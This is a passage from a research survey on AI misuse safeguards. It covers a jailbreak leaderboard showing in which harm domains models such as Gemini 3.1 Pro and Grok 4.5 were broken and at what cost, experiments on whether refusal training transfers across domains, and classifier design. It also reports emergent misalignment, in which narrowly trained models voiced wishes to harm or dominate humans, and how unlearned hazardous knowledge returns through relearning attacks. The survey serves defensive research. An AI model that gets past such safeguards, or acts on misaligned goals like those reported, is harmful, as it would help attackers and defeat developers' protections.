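Targeted investment is the most convincing explanation for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Both have external filters that act mainly on biology, and biology is where the attacks failed. In explosives and cyber, those filters blocked no plain requests, so the models had to rely on their own refusals to stop the attacks, and these often failed. Random search and the expert-chosen attacks succeeded in much the same places, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten combinations of model and domain, so the weak spots were not a product of one tester's habits.

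A rival explanation is the institute's point that categories with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to defend. Disagreement among FAR.AI's expert reviewers gives this some support. They agreed less often about requests on chemistry and explosives, where a question without a stated purpose is easier to read as innocent.

The results for nuclear and radiological weapons are the hardest to square with this explanation. Few people have a legitimate need for weapon designs, and the reviewers found the requests in this domain as clearly harmful as those in biology. Yet random search broke Gemini and Grok there for an estimated $393 and $136, and their outside filters stopped few or none of the plain requests, which should not have happened if clear borders were enough. Clear borders may make a safeguard cheaper to build and easier for users to accept, which could help explain why companies start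 with biology, but they don't protect a domain where nobody has built one.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that a model can be robust in five domains at once, but they seem to achieve it differently. Fable 5's outside safeguards blocked every plain request, including those about explosives, which Anthropic did not name when it described the classifiers' coverage. Anthropic set wide margins around chemistry, which may have extended the protection to explosives. If so, the safeguards probably blocked harmless questions about explosives too. The leaderboard doesn't measure how many, because all 360 requests are harmful, and a model that refused to discuss chemistry at all would get a perfect score in the chemistry column.

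GPT-5.6 Sol is the better candidate for general robustness. OpenAI's filters blocked few plain requests about explosives or nuclear material before the model answered, yet no attack was universal in either domain. Refusal training probably explains much of this resistance, although monitors that act while the model is writing an answer may have contributed. But without filters or monitors, the model refused few of the biology jailbreaks in OpenAI's harder tests. Those prompts were built to beat earlier GPT models, while FAR.AI used common attacks that it had not tailored to any model. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have learned to resist common attacks across many subjects, but not determined attackers.

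The institute's results support the same conclusion. FAR.AI found no universal cyber jailbreak in GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5, but the institute's experts broke the cyber safeguards of all three. OpenAI and Anthropic made repairs between the two sets of tests, but the method of attack probably matters more. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses because these cost more to run, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models. In February 2026, the institute (UK AISI) had announced its own automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI also tested only conversations, whereas the institute tried cyber tasks in which the model acts over many steps.

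FAR.AI built these limits into the Minimal Standard for Safeguards that it published with the leaderboard. A model meets the first version if no known or easily found attack of the tested types can reliably get usable help from it in the five domains. The standard is deliberately low. Other developers already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly, including monitors on a model's reasoning and activations and independent filters on its inputs and outputs. Passing does not certify a model as secure, and a company could pass with five separate domain-scoped classifiers and no general robustness.

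That possibility is hard to rule out for the two strongest models, because developers already defend all five domains. Explosives are the closest to an exception, since the usual CBRN lists omit them, but they are adjacent to chemical weapons. Timm and colleagues reason that a model with weak safeguards in these areas is probably vulnerable in others too, because developers have worked hardest on biological weapons and cyberattacks. It is reasonable to take this as a warning that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may also be vulnerable to misuse for fraud or extortion. The opposite inference, from strength in the five domains to strength elsewhere, is much weaker. The model that resisted the institute's experts for five hours in biology did less well when they switched to another subject.

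## Experiments on whether safety training in one domain spreads to others

Companies seldom publish which subjects their safety training covered, so attacking a finished model rarely shows whether its protection in one harm domain came from training in another. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by training a model or classifier on some kinds of harm and testing it on others. The published experiments mostly use small open models and plain requests. In these experiments, refusals spread substantially to untrained subjects, though often less than direct training on those subjects would achieve. There is much less evidence about what happens under attack.

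### Refusals on subjects left out of training

The cleanest test starts from a model with almost no safeguards. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, only to be helpful. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 92% of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. They then trained copies of this model on 1,000 more examples each, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half safe responses to harmful requests. The harmful requests were of many kinds for some copies, but covered only harassment or only illegal activities for others.

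The researchers used two other AI models to check 700 candidate harassment prompts for chemical or biological content, and removed the two prompts that had any. A similar check of the illegal-activity prompts found no misinformation. The ranges in the table cover four versions of each model, whose safe responses followed different ethical principles.

| Share of requests answered harmfully | Before safety training | Trained on many kinds of harm | Trained on harassment only | Trained on illegal activities only |
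|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 97.6% | 7.6–13.8% | 31.9–44.3% | 4.8–14.3% |
| Cybercrime | 89.2% | 5.8–19.6% | 24.2–38.8% | 10.4–21.9% |
| Misinformation | 90.7% | 3.0–24.1% | 9.3–51.9% | 13.3–28.9% |
| All 240 requests | 92.1% | 4.4–15.8% | 18.5–35.8% | 9.5–19.4% |

Training models to refuse harassment more than halved their harmful answers about chemistry and biology, but left two to five times as many as broad training did. Training on illegal activities seems to have worked about as well as broad training in chemistry and biology. This is weaker evidence that safety training spreads, because the researchers screened the illegal-activities prompts for misinformation but not for chemistry, so some may have overlapped with the test. For example, one published chemical and biological test prompt is about where to buy party drugs, which a model trained on illegal activities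 could easily recognise.

The wording of the safe responses also affected how much the training spread. When the harassment training used responses that appealed to good character, the models gave harmful answers to 9% of misinformation requests, compared with 52% when the responses appealed to deference to humans. Two developers could therefore train on the same domain and see very different amounts of spread.

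Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, found strong transfer with a different method. For each of five categories (crime, hate, sexual content, unqualified health advice and unqualified legal advice), they located the parts of a model most involved in refusing harmful requests and adjusted only those, changing less than 5% of its parameters. They then tested each edited model on all five categories.

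On Llama 3.1 8B, every edit raised refusals from 75% to between 88% and 96% on a 440-prompt test. Refusals of requests for health advice rose from 50% to at least 80%, whichever category the edit targeted. The smaller Gemma 3 4B was less consistent. Its refusals on health rose from 10% to between 50% and 70%, though the health test probably had only ten prompts. Oddly, the crime edit produced more refusals of legal-advice requests (95%) than the legal edit did (75%).

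A model that had become more cautious about everything would show the same pattern. General caution is unlikely to fully explain the results of the crime edits, since refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.2% to 2.6% on Llama and from 0.4% to 2.8% on Gemma. The health and legal edits led to more refusals of harmless prompts, with Llama refusing 10.8% of them after the health edit.

Kasliwal and colleagues also tried a set of ready-made jailbreaks on many subjects. Before editing, Llama refused 32% of them, and the edited versions refused 53% to 92%. This is some evidence that robustness can spread along with refusals of plain requests. But nobody tailored the attacks to the edited models, and each result comes from a single training run.

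### Safeguard classifiers on unfamiliar topics

A classifier outside the model can be tested in the same way. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes one with 86 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot has. The researchers chose four topics at random and retrained the classifier without any examples about them. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

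| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Violence | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The drop for copyright is worse than the F1 scores suggest. The dataset gives topic labels only to unsafe prompts, so each topic's test presumably contained no harmless ones. If so, a classifier that catches a share r of the unsafe prompts scores F1 = 2r/(1 + r), and the share of copyright prompts caught fell from about 77% to 45%.

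The other three topics probably held up because similar material stayed in the training data. For instance, the dataset has a second category for misinformation that causes material harm, and another for toxic language. It has no category similar to copyright, and a request to reproduce a book chapter doesn't sound dangerous. If this explanation is right, a classifier covers an unlisted domain to the extent that the domain resembles a listed one. If the list contains only weapons, the classifier would be much more likely to cover crop disease than fraud.

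Finished classifiers show similar gaps. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a widely used content classifier, caught 85% of ordinary violations but only 54% of hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent, at about the same false positive rate. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested many classifiers against the rules of real platforms. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity, a category close to fraud.

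### What different harms share inside a model

Transfer would make sense if a model used the same internal mechanism for many kinds of harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. Disabling the parameters that contribute most to harmful answers, between one in 200,000 and one in 100,000 of the model's total, sharply reduced such answers under strong jailbreaks and left most other abilities intact. Parameters identified from malware examples alone also mattered for hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm.

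This separation between harmful and ordinary abilities appeared mainly in models that had already had safety training. That training may therefore have combined different harmful abilities into one mechanism, which would help later safety training in one domain spread to others. A drawback of this sharing is that the altered models also refused more harmless questions about personal finance.

Refusal also seems to have shared parts. Kasliwal and colleagues compared the parts of Llama most involved in refusing each category of request, selecting a fifth of the candidates for each. For any two categories, 57% of the parts in either set appeared in both, on average, compared with about 11% for random sets of the same size. But the location of these parts may matter less than this overlap suggests. Editing the parts of Gemma least involved in refusing crime still raised its refusals from 35%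 to 80%, while editing the most involved parts raised them to 91%.

Models' internal states also differ between kinds of harm. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) could identify each of ten harm categories from a model's internal state, scoring a prompt from the category higher than one from outside it between 89% and 97% of the time. Training could therefore teach a model to refuse harmful requests in general or only those on one subject, probably depending on the training examples. Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifier is an extreme case of single-subject training, because its training data labelled ransomware and counterfeiting as harmless.

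### Topic words and expert borders

A classifier may also learn to detect a list of alarming words rather than harm itself. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* shows how much this depends on the training data. The researchers trained a larger version of their classifier separately on two datasets, then hid the three words in each prompt that it rated most unsafe. Its F1 on test prompts from the same dataset fell from 88 to 78 for one dataset and from 88 to 38 for the other.

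The version that depended more on a few words also wrongly flagged 22% of harmless prompts containing words such as "kill", as in killing a computer process, compared with 1.6% for the other version. In a new domain, such a classifier is likely to miss harmful requests phrased in unfamiliar vocabulary and block harmless ones that use the old vocabulary.

Probes that read a model's activations have the same weakness. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. A blocking threshold set on one dataset also didn't work on another, so a developer would have to recalibrate a probe for each new domain, even if the probe ranked requests correctly.

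*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that probes that separate harmful from harmless text well in general can do much worse when both concern the same material, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. In the cases the paper calls an entanglement wall, resetting the threshold didn't remove the errors. Cyber safeguards cause most of their trouble when they have to make this kind of distinction, and training on unrelated harms is unlikely to help.

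The need for expert knowledge limits transfer in a similar way. Training a model to refuse harassment may teach it to recognise hostility, but it doesn't teach the model which laboratory step an attacker is missing. The plain requests that Grok 4.5 answered in FAR.AI's test, for example, were all technical. General training on harm should help most with requests that sound malicious, but many requests in the catastrophic domains don't sound that way.

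### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case of narrow training with broad effects, the effects were harmful. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained models to write insecure code that users had not asked for. OpenAI's GPT-4o then began to express a wish to harm or dominate humans when asked about unrelated subjects. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of responses were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

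Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that the narrow training erodes the model's existing safety training. This is hard to reconcile with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse became broadly misaligned to a similar degree. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports another view, that general misalignment is easier and more stable for a model to learn than misbehaviour confined to one task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, add that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions.

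Later work has had more success preventing the effect than repairing it:

- **Stopping early.** In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a model trained for 40 steps became misaligned, while one stopped after eight had learned the task and stayed aligned. In some other cases stopping early meant settling for 75–87% of the progress on the task.
- **Blocking the change during training.** *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a pattern of activity that Qwen2.5 14B, an open model, already had before the narrow training. Removing this pattern throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.
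- **Disabling parameters beforehand.** Orgad and colleagues reduced the misalignment by removing a small set of parameters before the narrow training. In most cases, parameters identified from one narrow subject also worked for another.
- **Correcting the trained model.** *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty afterwards lowered the figure only to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another.

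These percentages come from different questions and graders, so they shouldn't be ranked. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different grader scores the same answers.

Del Pinal and colleagues tested whether a little safety training on one subject makes a model safer on others, and found that it does. They call this emergent alignment, the converse of emergent misalignment. But safety has to spread much more completely than misalignment to matter. A model that goes wrong in 6% of its answers is alarming, while a safeguard that stops only 60% of harmful requests is close to useless against someone willing to rephrase. The models given safety training on harassment still answered roughly a third or more of the chemical and biological requests.

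How much a model refused before the training also matters. Almost any safety training might help a model that refuses almost nothing. Commercial models already refuse most plain requests, and the safeguards developers add for listed domains mainly make them more resistant to jailbreaks. Grok 4.5's gain in biology, which didn't visibly extend to chemistry, is closer to that situation than the Mistral experiment is.

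The security-course comparison suggests another reason for caution, because identical code had different effects depending on the intentions it implied. Sabotaging a user's program without being asked implies generally bad intentions, whereas declining a question about nerve agents implies much less, since a callous assistant with one rule against chemical weapons would decline it too. The effects of refusal examples might spread further if the examples explain what is wrong with the request. This is a conjecture, though it would fit the large differences between Del Pinal's four sets of principles.

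### One narrow domain under attack

Protection that spreads to other domains is of little use if it fails under attack in its original domain. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) studied a deliberately narrow task, stopping a model from helping someone make a bomb. A defence counted as broken only if the answer went well beyond Wikipedia and gave enough detail for a lethal device. The paper tested leading models with ordinary safety training, models with extra training against jailbreaks, and several classifiers. Every defence failed against at least one kind of attack.

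The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo extra training to refuse 3,725 attacks covering many kinds of harm, including bombs. The three resulting versions resisted all 321 known bomb-making jailbreaks in a test set, as well as an automated attacker whose methods resembled those in the training data. But when a different sort of request was used on the same subject, they gave forbidden help between 10% and 60% of the time. The resistance to familiar attacks didn't reliably extend to an unfamiliar one, even within a single domain.

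Wang and colleagues then built their own classifier, which read the whole conversation and worked through a checklist. It did better than the others, but one of the 321 known jailbreaks consistently got past it. Attempts to improve it further either made the system less useful or failed to make it more robust overall.

Defences have improved a great deal since 2024. Mrinank Sharma and Jesse Mu, who co-wrote the 2024 study, went on to co-write *Constitutional Classifiers*, and GPT-6 Astra resisted most jailbreaks from attackers held out of its training. The 2024 result is still a reason to be cautious about optimistic readings of the transfer experiments, because most of those experiments test plain requests, which the 2024 defences already seemed to handle well.

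### Classifiers that read a written policy

A developer can write a policy stating what is forbidden in a new domain and have a classifier apply it, instead of relying on safety training to spread from other domains. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models for this purpose, called gpt-oss-safeguard. Each takes a policy and a piece of content and reasons about whether the content breaks the policy, so a developer can add a domain by writing a document instead of collecting examples and retraining. OpenAI has since published ready-made policies on six teen-safety subjects, including dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals.

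OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal model of the same type, and with the general-purpose model from which OpenAI built the larger of the two.

| Model | All supplied policies judged correctly | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat (real chatbot queries) |
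|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The accuracy in the first column looks low partly because the classifier received several policies at once and had to judge the content correctly under every one. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each. Even so, errors accumulate as a developer adds domains, much as false positives do with separate classifiers.

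OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach when a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier, or when the subject is too nuanced for a small one. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can perform better. The extra training included no additional biological or cybersecurity data, and neither public test set tests the distinctions experts draw in those fields. A policy written by virologists might work well with these models, but the published scores don't show that it would.

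Other designs have scored higher on their own tests. *Jev-Guard* (2026) first selects the relevant rules from a branching set of policies, then judges the content. It was right in 93.7% of 7,033 cases, and the two steps together took about a quarter of a second. Accuracy varies a lot with the policies. The mid-sized version of *AdaGuard* (2026) scored 89.3% on one test of user-written rules and 71.8% on another.

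Such classifiers also may not follow the policy text closely. *LPG* (2026) took content that broke a policy, deleted only the rule it broke, and asked for a new verdict. The correct answer was now "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built for reading policies, did so only 36% of the time. It had apparently learned a fixed idea of what is harmful and often applied it regardless of the policy. A classifier like that could also miss conduct that only a newly added rule forbids.

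Training on the policy itself seems to help. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared putting rules in an AI agent's own instructions with training a separate classifier on examples of compliance and violation. The classifier cut successful attacks by 40–44% relative to the instructions and rejected fewer harmless requests. A written policy may therefore work best as a quick first safeguard for a new domain while the developer gathers examples.

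Reasoning about a policy is too slow and expensive to apply to everything, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines. These classifiers also have to recognise the new subject, which brings back some of the old scoping.

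## Unlearning dangerous knowledge after training

Refusal training and safeguard classifiers leave dangerous knowledge inside a model and try to stop users from getting it out. Unlearning aims to remove that knowledge, so that a successful jailbreak reveals little. The technique first drew interest because privacy law can require a company to erase a person's data. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes privacy as the most viable use of unlearning, because a person's records are specific and identifiable. The knowledge needed for a biological weapon can't be defined as clearly.

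Much of the research on removing weapons knowledge relies on a benchmark and a method from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024). Researchers can remove one subject from a model and then test neighbouring ones, which gives unusually direct evidence of how much a domain-scoped safeguard affects subjects outside its domain.

### What WMDP measures

Anthropic ran the questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) through its classifiers before releasing Claude Opus 4. The benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

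The 1,273 biology questions focus on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. They cover dual-use virology, past weapons programmes, research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and knowledge that gives more people access to them. The 1,987 cyber questions follow the stages of an attack, and more than 60% of them concern finding flaws and preparing to exploit them, which is often the hardest stage. The 408 chemistry questions range from obtaining materials to deploying a chemical weapon or explosive.

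These questions are all proxies, because a public test of actual weapons instructions would be dangerous. They cover knowledge that leads towards the dangerous information, is close to it, or is one component of it. Experts flagged questions they considered too sensitive, and Li and colleagues left those out of the public set.

A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, since it may know the facts without being able to combine them into a working plan. The biology questions may also reward memorisation, because many of them draw on open-access papers that models had probably seen in training.

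### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which scrambles a model's internal activations when the model processes hazardous text and leaves them unchanged otherwise. RMU trains on a "forget set" of hazardous text and a "retain set" of ordinary text. The biology forget set consists of the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and the cyber forget set consists of filtered documents from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. RMU does not train on the questions themselves.

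The method adjusts the model's weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = mean over F of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α × mean over R of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

- **L** is the total loss, the quantity that training reduces.
- **F** and **R** are the forget set and the retain set. Each mean runs over the tokens in a text and then over the texts.
- **t** is a single token.
- **h(t)** is the list of activations that the changing model produces for that token at one chosen layer, and **h₀(t)** is the same list from a frozen copy of the original model.
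- **u** is a random direction, a vector of length 1 that the researchers draw once and then keep fixed.
- **c** sets how large the activations on hazardous text should become.
- **α** sets how much weight the retain term has against the forget term.
- **‖·‖²** is the squared distance between two lists of activations.

The first term shrinks as every hazardous token produces more nearly the same oversized, meaningless activations, c·u, which later layers cannot turn into an answer. The second term grows as the model's activations on ordinary text move away from the original model's. An earlier version of the method pushed activations towards those of a novice, but the researchers found that it worked because it made the activations larger, so a random direction worked equally well. RMU changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. To remove two subjects, it alternates between them.

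Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers and ordinary programming text as retain sets to protect the neighbouring subjects. RMU worked better with unrelated Wikipedia articles, because a retain set close to the forget set risked reteaching the model what it had just lost. With Wikipedia as the retain set, no part of the training was designed to preserve the model's knowledge of ordinary virology.

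### What the models lost

Li and colleagues used RMU to remove biology and cyber knowledge from three open models. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before and after. The lower five rows test harmless knowledge and come from MMLU, the broad academic test.

| Questions | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
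| WMDP cyber | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| All MMLU subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

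Scores on the two targeted subjects fell most of the way to the level of random guessing, 25%, while the MMLU average fell by only one or two points. That average hides large losses in subjects closely related to the targeted ones. Zephyr's margin above 25% shrank by 84% on dangerous biology and by 97% on introductory virology, and Yi's virology score fell below 25%. MMLU has nearly 60 subjects, so the collapse of one lowers the average by about half a point, and a developer who checked only the average would miss it.

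Unlearning did less damage to subjects less related to the targeted knowledge. College biology lost about a tenth of its above-chance score in Zephyr and less in the other two models. Computer security lost between 40% and 64%, while college computer science changed little.

Useful spillover followed the same pattern. Li and colleagues privately tested Zephyr on 122 of the biology questions that experts had judged too sensitive to publish. It scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so RMU had also removed dangerous knowledge that the public benchmark does not contain. However, the private questions came from the same writing process as the public ones, and the researchers did not test a more distant biological threat such as crop disease.

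Chemistry tests whether the effects of unlearning spread to another harm domain. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general abilities. Removing biology and cyber knowledge did not change Zephyr's score on dangerous chemistry, and the other two models lost 0.5 and 3.2 points. A cruder method, tried for comparison, reduced Zephyr's chemistry score from 45.8% to 33.8%, but it also made the model worse at almost everything, cutting its MMLU average from 58.1% to 40.7%.

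RMU therefore weakened both dangerous and harmless knowledge in adjacent areas, but had little effect on either in a different science. In the refusal experiments, by contrast, training on harassment carried over to chemistry and biology. Refusals can depend on a request's apparent purpose, whereas RMU acts on text that resembles the forget set, regardless of how the text will be used, so there is little reason to expect that removing virology knowledge would make a model less useful for fraud.

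### How far the damage spreads

Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove school and university subjects, and found it less able to separate subjects whose content was closer. Removing law from Zephyr cut its score in jurisprudence, which they had hoped to preserve, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing physics lowered its mathematics score by about five points, and removing economics lowered its econometrics score by about four.

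*PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) measured this fading more systematically. It built 100 small forget sets from Wikipedia articles on ten topics, removed each from two open models with three methods, and then tested every topic using perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. With the harshest method, Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the removed texts, 3.8-fold on other texts about the same topic and 2.4-fold on unrelated topics. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively.

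The harshest method has no retain term, which explains much of the damage to unrelated topics. The two gentler methods had far smaller effects, but the order stayed the same in every combination of model and method. None of the three methods was RMU and none of the topics was hazardous, so the effect sizes may not carry over to weapons knowledge, but their direction agrees with the virology result. *PreUnlearn* also reports that damage weakens at the border of a topic but extends beyond it.

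Some of this damage can be predicted before unlearning. Su and colleagues trained simple statistical models to estimate it from the forget set and the text at risk. In the Llama case, the best of these explained about 71% of the variation in damage on a topic not used to train it. A developer could use such estimates to compare possible forget sets and discard those predicted to do the most damage.

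Unlearning remains hardest in dual-use subjects. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard methods, including RMU, cause severe forgetting of harmless tasks when dangerous and ordinary expertise share the same internal representations. According to *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), evaluations have mostly tested whether the target knowledge is gone and whether the model still works in general, not whether it keeps harmless knowledge closely related to the target.

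A smaller forget set would preserve more harmless knowledge, but Barez and colleagues warn that a model may then use that knowledge to rebuild the missing ability. A larger set soon removes too much, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), a critique aimed at policymakers, points out that removing all of high school chemistry to prevent misuse would probably be overbroad.

Li and colleagues thought unlearning was more promising in biology than in cybersecurity, because some dangerous biological knowledge has little defensive value. A model could lose its knowledge of the history of weapons programmes without becoming much worse at helping to develop countermeasures. They expected unlearning to harm defenders more in cybersecurity, and suggested giving approved users the original model and everyone else the unlearned one.

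### Hidden more than removed

The original durability tests were encouraging but limited. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to read the answers from the unlearned models' activations, but the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated attack on one question from each domain. The attack broke the original Yi model in under 50 steps, while the unlearned version was still producing only gibberish after 2,500.

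When the researchers trained an unlearned model on cyber text, its WMDP cyber score recovered. They acknowledged this but placed it outside their threat model, since a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning as the last step before release. They also acknowledged that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. They divided the supposedly forgotten facts into groups, chosen so that knowing the facts in one group would not help a model guess those in another. They then retaught the model some groups and tested it on the rest. A model that had lost the remaining facts could not recover them this way. For every method they tested, including RMU, the model regained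 at least 88% of its earlier accuracy on facts it had learned in its original training. This result covers models that kept nearly all their performance on other subjects after unlearning, which are the only ones a developer would want to release.

The 88% includes lucky guesses. On a four-option test, a model that originally scored 60% and now scores 53% has regained 88% of its accuracy, but only 80% of its accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. Even after correcting for guessing, most of the knowledge had survived.

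Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which hand-written jailbreaks obtained harmful information from RMU models that had resisted many automated attacks. For a company that never releases its weights, these jailbreaks are more worrying than attacks that require access to the weights. Unlearning was also supposed to make jailbreaks harmless.

This fragility and the damage in neighbouring subjects may have the same cause. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) argues that the usual methods disrupt representations shared by harmful and harmless abilities. The disruption damages the harmless abilities, and a little further training restores both kinds. If so, a more precise method should improve both selectivity and durability. The paper's method, which tries to alter only what is specific to the target facts, was more than 30 times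 as robust as earlier ones and caused a thirtieth of the disruption.

Those gains apply to the facts in WMDP. The same paper estimates that adequate protection in biology and cybersecurity would require removing orders of magnitude more facts, and that the available forget sets contain mostly harmless text. It also suggests that models may be able to guess some WMDP answers, which would make some forgotten knowledge appear to return when it hasn't.

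Evaluations grew tougher after 2024. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested 65 models, made with eight unlearning methods, against 11 kinds of attack, including some that alter the model itself. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (early 2026) reported that none of the well-known methods it tested on WMDP biology prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough training settings.

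*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reached the same conclusion about its own methods but found a partial remedy, which was to save the change that unlearning had made to the weights and add it again after the model was retrained. This lowered the biology score even in models retrained directly on the forbidden material. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model through an online service could do this cheaply after each fine-tuning run, but a developer cannot do it once it has published the weights.

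### Methods built to last

The most promising route to durability discards the old weights, or much of what is in them. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began with an idealised case. They trained one small model that had never seen Korean, then trained a second model, which knew Korean, to imitate the first until the two behaved almost identically. When trained on some Korean text, the second model learned the language much faster than the first. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same outputs, learned about as slowly as the first, so a model can keep knowledge in its weights even when it behaves like one that never had it.

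This suggests a simple recipe: apply ordinary unlearning, then train a fresh model to imitate the result. Because that costs nearly as much as training from scratch, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model partway and repairing it by imitation. The damaged weights are a mixture:

starting weights = (1 − m) × unlearned weights + m × s × random noise

Here m runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights), and s scales the noise. With a higher m, the forgetting is more durable but the repair takes more computation. At the strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

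Lee and colleagues obtained those figures on small models trained to forget Korean or multiplication and division. On WMDP they used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with m at 0.25. The method slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but the MMLU score fell by an average of 4.88%, and some rival methods balanced resistance to relearning and general ability about as well. The researchers attribute the weaker result to too little training, since their repair used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training.

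Companies already distil large models into cheaper ones, so they could protect the cheaper models by adding an unlearning step to that process at little extra cost. To protect a flagship model this way, the developer would have to pay again for much of the original training.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared unlearning methods at points where the models had forgotten equally well, which many earlier comparisons had not done, and found that its own addition reduced how much knowledge returned. In November, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reported results on Zephyr 7B, one of the models Li and colleagues had used. After a standard unlearning method, the model answered about 26% of the biology questions correctly. Relearning from just 60 examples raised this to 63%, almost exactly the score Li and colleagues had measured before any unlearning.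 With the paper's added protection, accuracy reached only 36% after the same relearning.

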